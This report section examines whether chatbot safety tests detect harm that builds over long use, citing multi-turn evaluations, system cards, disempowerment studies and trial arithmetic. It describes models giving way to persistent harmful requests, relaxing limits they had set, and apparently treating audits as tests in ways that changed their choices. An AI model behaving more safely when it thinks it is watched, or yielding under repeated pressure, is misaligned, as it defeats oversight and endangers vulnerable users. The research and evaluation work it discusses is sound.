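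Content rules that would be acceptable for everyone depend less on age checks. California already applies its suicide protocol to users of all ages. Companies could also stop chatbots from making any user feel guilty for leaving, without asking adults for identification. A compulsory two-hour cap is much harder to extend to adults, so it needs a reliable way to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

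## Whether safety evaluations can detect cumulative harm

California's new law will require companies to have their chatbots audited, but auditors can report only the harms that tests can detect. A safety evaluation is a test that developers or outsiders run on a model, usually before its release. In a single-turn evaluation, they send one message and score the reply. In a multi-turn evaluation, they score the replies across a longer conversation, often with another model playing the user.

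Such tests can miss the harm of long use in two ways. The chatbot's replies may get worse late in a conversation, so that it refuses a dangerous request in the first message but agrees to it in the eightieth. Testers can find this by running longer conversations. Alternatively, the replies may stay acceptable while the user changes, which only evidence about the user can reveal. For example, a chatbot may mildly agree every evening from January to June that friends can't be trusted, and remain just as polite throughout, while the user gradually stops phoning anyone.

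Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, argue that most safety evaluations score single replies and that multi-turn evaluations tend to assume a malicious user. They also point out that classifying a reply as friendly does not show whether it made anyone dependent. Researchers have to measure dependence in the users themselves.

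### Replies that get worse during a conversation

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* reports how three fairly small, freely downloadable models from OpenAI, Meta and Google responded to persistent pressure. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. A separate classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

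| Point in the conversation | Replies judged safe (range across models and goals) |
|---|---|
| 1st reply | 85–100% |
| 6th reply | 38–61% |
| 51st reply | 15–44% |

For the shorter conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message and followed all 2,048 paths through the resulting tree. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and goal.

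In all six combinations, at least two-thirds of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply. Testers can therefore discover that a model gives way under pressure without running very long conversations, though they would need them to measure the full decline.

The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful as the conversations went on, but the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the earlier exchanges matter as well as the latest message, perhaps because a model that has given way once tends to keep doing so. However, the classifier may have missed indirectly worded harmful requests. The researchers also don't claim that length alone caused the decline, since the number of turns, the repeated requests and the earlier concessions all increased together. They could separate these by having a model chat about gardening for 50 turns before its first harmful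 request.

The study covers only two harmful goals and relies on one classifier, so it can't show how common the problem is. A user who keeps pressing for a forbidden answer also has little in common with a lonely person who talks about their day.

Longer conversations carry more risk even if a chatbot's replies don't become less safe as the conversation goes on. If 1% of its replies on some topic are unsafe, each independently of the others, a conversation with 51 replies has a 40% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

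OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in October 2025 that its updated model was over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, the company reported that a further update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

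Those two announcements are hard to reconcile unless the tests were very different. A score that rose by 50% must have started at 67% or below, since it can't exceed 100%, or at 50% or below if OpenAI meant percentage points. So even after the October announcement, ChatGPT was failing in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm in one test set. OpenAI had designed that set to be challenging, so real users probably met such failures much less often. But a claim that a chatbot is "95% reliable" in long conversations is hard to interpret unless we know which conversations were tested.

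OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the user's harmful intent is typically clear from the whole conversation but not from any single message. The company ran the test with and without the notes that carry warning signs over from earlier chats, and reports significant gains on every set of conversations. This test is closer to how a crisis might develop, but it still measures the chatbot's behavior rather than what happens to the user.

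### What laboratories test before release

A system card is the report a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August, includes tests in which simulated users respond to whatever the chatbot has just said. Earlier versions of these tests used fixed conversations and scored only the last reply. The new ones score every reply, and the result is the share that complied with OpenAI's policies:

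| Topic of the simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model, noting that undesirable responses had not increased when it tried the model on live traffic. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

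Either result could be misleading. OpenAI built the simulations around cases that its models were already handling badly, so a fall there may hardly affect ordinary users. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and a live test can easily miss a change in them. Outsiders can't judge which explanation is more likely because the card omits the number of such conversations in the live test.

OpenAI's emotional reliance score is based on whether replies break its policies on unhealthy dependence, so a score of 96.1% doesn't mean that 96.1% of users avoided becoming dependent.

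Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the length of a test affects the result. The model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm. But it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of multi-turn conversations, in which another Claude model played the user from a description written by experts. That figure rose to 94% when the model was given the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. A companion that another developer builds on the model lacks such instructions unless the developer writes them.

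In wider multi-turn testing, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before the user's intent was clear and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic lists sustaining such judgements over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

OpenAI's 90.1% is a share of replies and Anthropic's 60% is a share of whole conversations, so the two figures don't show which chatbot is safer. If each conversation had ten replies and mistakes were independent, a model that got 95% of its replies right would complete only 60% of conversations without a mistake, and one that got 90.1% right would complete 35%. Mistakes probably cluster in a few conversations, which would put the real figure above 35%. The two companies also use different scenarios and rules.

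Even one company's scores are hard to compare over time. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic regularly updates its tests, so a lower score for Fable 5.1 would not necessarily mean that it is worse.

The mental-health section of the Fable 5.1 card covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but has no test of emotional reliance. OpenAI tests for it in the simulations above and in a separate set of tests for under-18s. Neither company's card reports whether people who used the model for months slept less or saw less of their friends.

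Independent tests have similar limits. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model versions from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with people who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, using information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in role-play or creative writing. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, long enough to reveal some failures that appear late in a conversation but much too short to represent months of use.

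A model may also behave differently if it detects that the user is simulated. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which look for misbehaviour such as deception. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. According to the post, Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. These audits were not mental-health tests, but the same problem could arise in such tests, and a chatbot that is more careful with simulated users than with real ones would look safer than it is.

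### Four ways to look for changes in people

Researchers who want to know whether users change can choose among four main methods:

| Method | What researchers observe | Cost | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | The chatbot's replies to an invented person | Low, with results in hours or days | Whether real people would change |
| Analysis of real conversations | What people and chatbots wrote | Low for the company, but outsiders rarely get access | Life away from the screen |
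| User surveys | What people report about their lives | Moderate | Causes, and changes people don't notice |
| Long trials | Differences between randomly assigned groups | High, and takes months | Rare harms, and models released since |

A simulation can cover six months of conversations in an afternoon. Researchers could have a model play someone who grows more isolated each week and check whether the chatbot ever suggests calling a friend. This could show how the chatbot treats such a person, but it couldn't show whether the chatbot makes people isolated, because the researchers would have decided in advance that the user becomes isolated.

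Real conversations avoid this problem, and companies have many of them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automatic classifiers to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values.

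Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, a risk of severely distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software (below 1%). In one pattern, people had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

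The rates depend on the classifier's accuracy. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe. That is a lenient standard, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe ones.

Sharma and colleagues could follow changes within a conversation, and found that distorted beliefs usually escalated as it went on. But for privacy reasons they analysed each transcript separately, so they couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next. A rate of 0.076% means 760 severe cases in a million conversations. These could come from 760 people with one each or from ten people with 76 each. An exposure-based model is mainly about people like those ten, and the researchers couldn't determine from separate transcripts whether such people exist.

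Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found that people had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Their definition also excludes the loss of a skill unless the person needs that skill to understand the world or act on their values, and none of the three categories is designed to detect lost sleep.

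Researchers can use surveys to ask about sleep and friends directly, but self-selection remains a problem. Surveys are more useful when researchers combine them with conversation records, as Phang and colleagues did with ChatGPT users and as Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues recommend. If the same people answered a few questions every month for a year, researchers could at least see whether a change in their conversations came before a change in their lives.

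Trials are the best way to establish the cause, but researchers must pay and track many people. Among the chatbot trials described so far, the longest randomly assigned use was eight weeks, in Velez and colleagues' trial of covert argument. No trial has yet tested the six months or more of daily use that worries many supporters of exposure limits.

### How many people a trial needs

If a harm either happens to someone or doesn't, researchers can estimate the number of people they need in each of two groups with a standard formula:

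n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people harmed in the two groups. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, a warm chatbot produced one more dependency-like profile for every 23 people than a cold one did, a rise of 4.35 percentage points, from about 21% to just over 25%. For a difference this size, the formula gives roughly 1,500 people per group, or 3,000 in all. Recruiting that many is demanding but possible, as Fréget and colleagues recruited four times as many.

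Rare harms are much harder to detect. If a new model raised the rate of some serious harm from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 users, the trial would need about 78,000 people per group to detect the increase. With only 1,500 per group, researchers would expect one or two cases in one group and two or three in the other, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Yet Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and among that many people the same increase would mean 400,000 extra cases.

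Even 78,000 people per group would be enough only if researchers could identify every case without error. A classifier that caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 11.0 people per 1,000 in one group and 11.5 in the other, most of them false alarms. Detecting this difference would take about 710,000 people per group, nine times as many.

Sample size is a much smaller obstacle for AI companies than for anyone who wants to check their work. Outside researchers could hardly recruit 156,000 people, let alone 1.4 million, but a company with 800 million weekly users could run an experiment on 156,000 by assigning 0.02% of them to two versions of a chatbot. The company would still need their informed consent and a way to learn about their lives, such as a survey.

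Any evaluator who runs a long trial may find that the model has been replaced before the trial ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June. Fable 5.1 followed 12 weeks later, on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks after that. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May and June and replaced it in August. If researchers had started a six-month trial of Fable 5 on its release day, two newer versions would have appeared before they had results.

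Long trials can still be useful. A company could keep an old model running for the participants, as long as it fixed any dangerous faults. Researchers could also test a feature that outlasts individual models, such as memory, warmth or a daily limit. A finding that memory makes people lonelier over six months would remain useful after the model was replaced, although researchers would have to check that memory worked the same way in the new one.

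### Is monitoring after release the right tool?

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether it deceives people or helps them do harm. Critics say these tests miss cumulative harm, which is part of what Li and colleagues mean by trajectory neglect. The critics are largely right about changes in the user, because a model could pass every test described above even if its users slowly lost touch with their friends.

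The natural reply is that nobody should expect a test before release to detect harm that takes six months to develop, and that companies should look for it afterwards. OpenAI makes a similar argument about models that work on their own for long periods, saying that test conditions will never perfectly match those of actual use. While using one such model internally, its staff noticed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access.

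Turning recorded failures into tests works well for replies that get worse in long conversations, because every bad reply leaves a record that engineers can find. OpenAI's example was of this kind, since the problem was the model's own actions. The method works less well when the user changes, because an isolated user's conversations may look much like a contented user's. To detect loneliness or lost sleep, a company would have to monitor people as well as conversations, for instance by regularly asking a sample of consenting users how much they sleep and whom they see.

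Obvious measures such as user approval may even be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that monitored only approval ratings might conclude that these conversations were going especially well. The researchers also found that users' feedback contained more such conversations over a year, particularly after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether the models had changed, people had come to trust them more, or different people were sending feedback.

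Monitoring needs a comparison group to establish what caused a change among users. If loneliness among users rises between October and January, the cause may be a new model or the winter. A company could distinguish the two by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version for several months after upgrading everyone else. This seems easier to justify than many experiments, since the company would already have judged both versions safe to release.

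Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on the results. In August 2026, self-harm responses got worse in one OpenAI test but not in another, and the company went ahead with the release. That may have been the right decision, but it would be easier to trust if OpenAI had announced in advance what result would make it delay a release or withdraw a model. Without such a commitment, a company under pressure to launch can find a reason to prefer the more reassuring test.

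Tests before release could do more than they do now. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues suggest that once experiments with people have shown that a behaviour causes harm, researchers can quickly test new models for it. Trials have already linked warmth to attachment, and flattery to lower satisfaction with other people. Measuring these traits in a new model takes hours, not months. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for relationship-seeking with just 100 prompts each.

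Such a test is useful only to the extent that its scores predict a model's effects on people. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so making a very warm model less warm could increase attachment. Developers might also train a model to avoid the kinds of flattery in the test while it learned others. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the trials with people every year or two to check that the quick test still predicted those effects.
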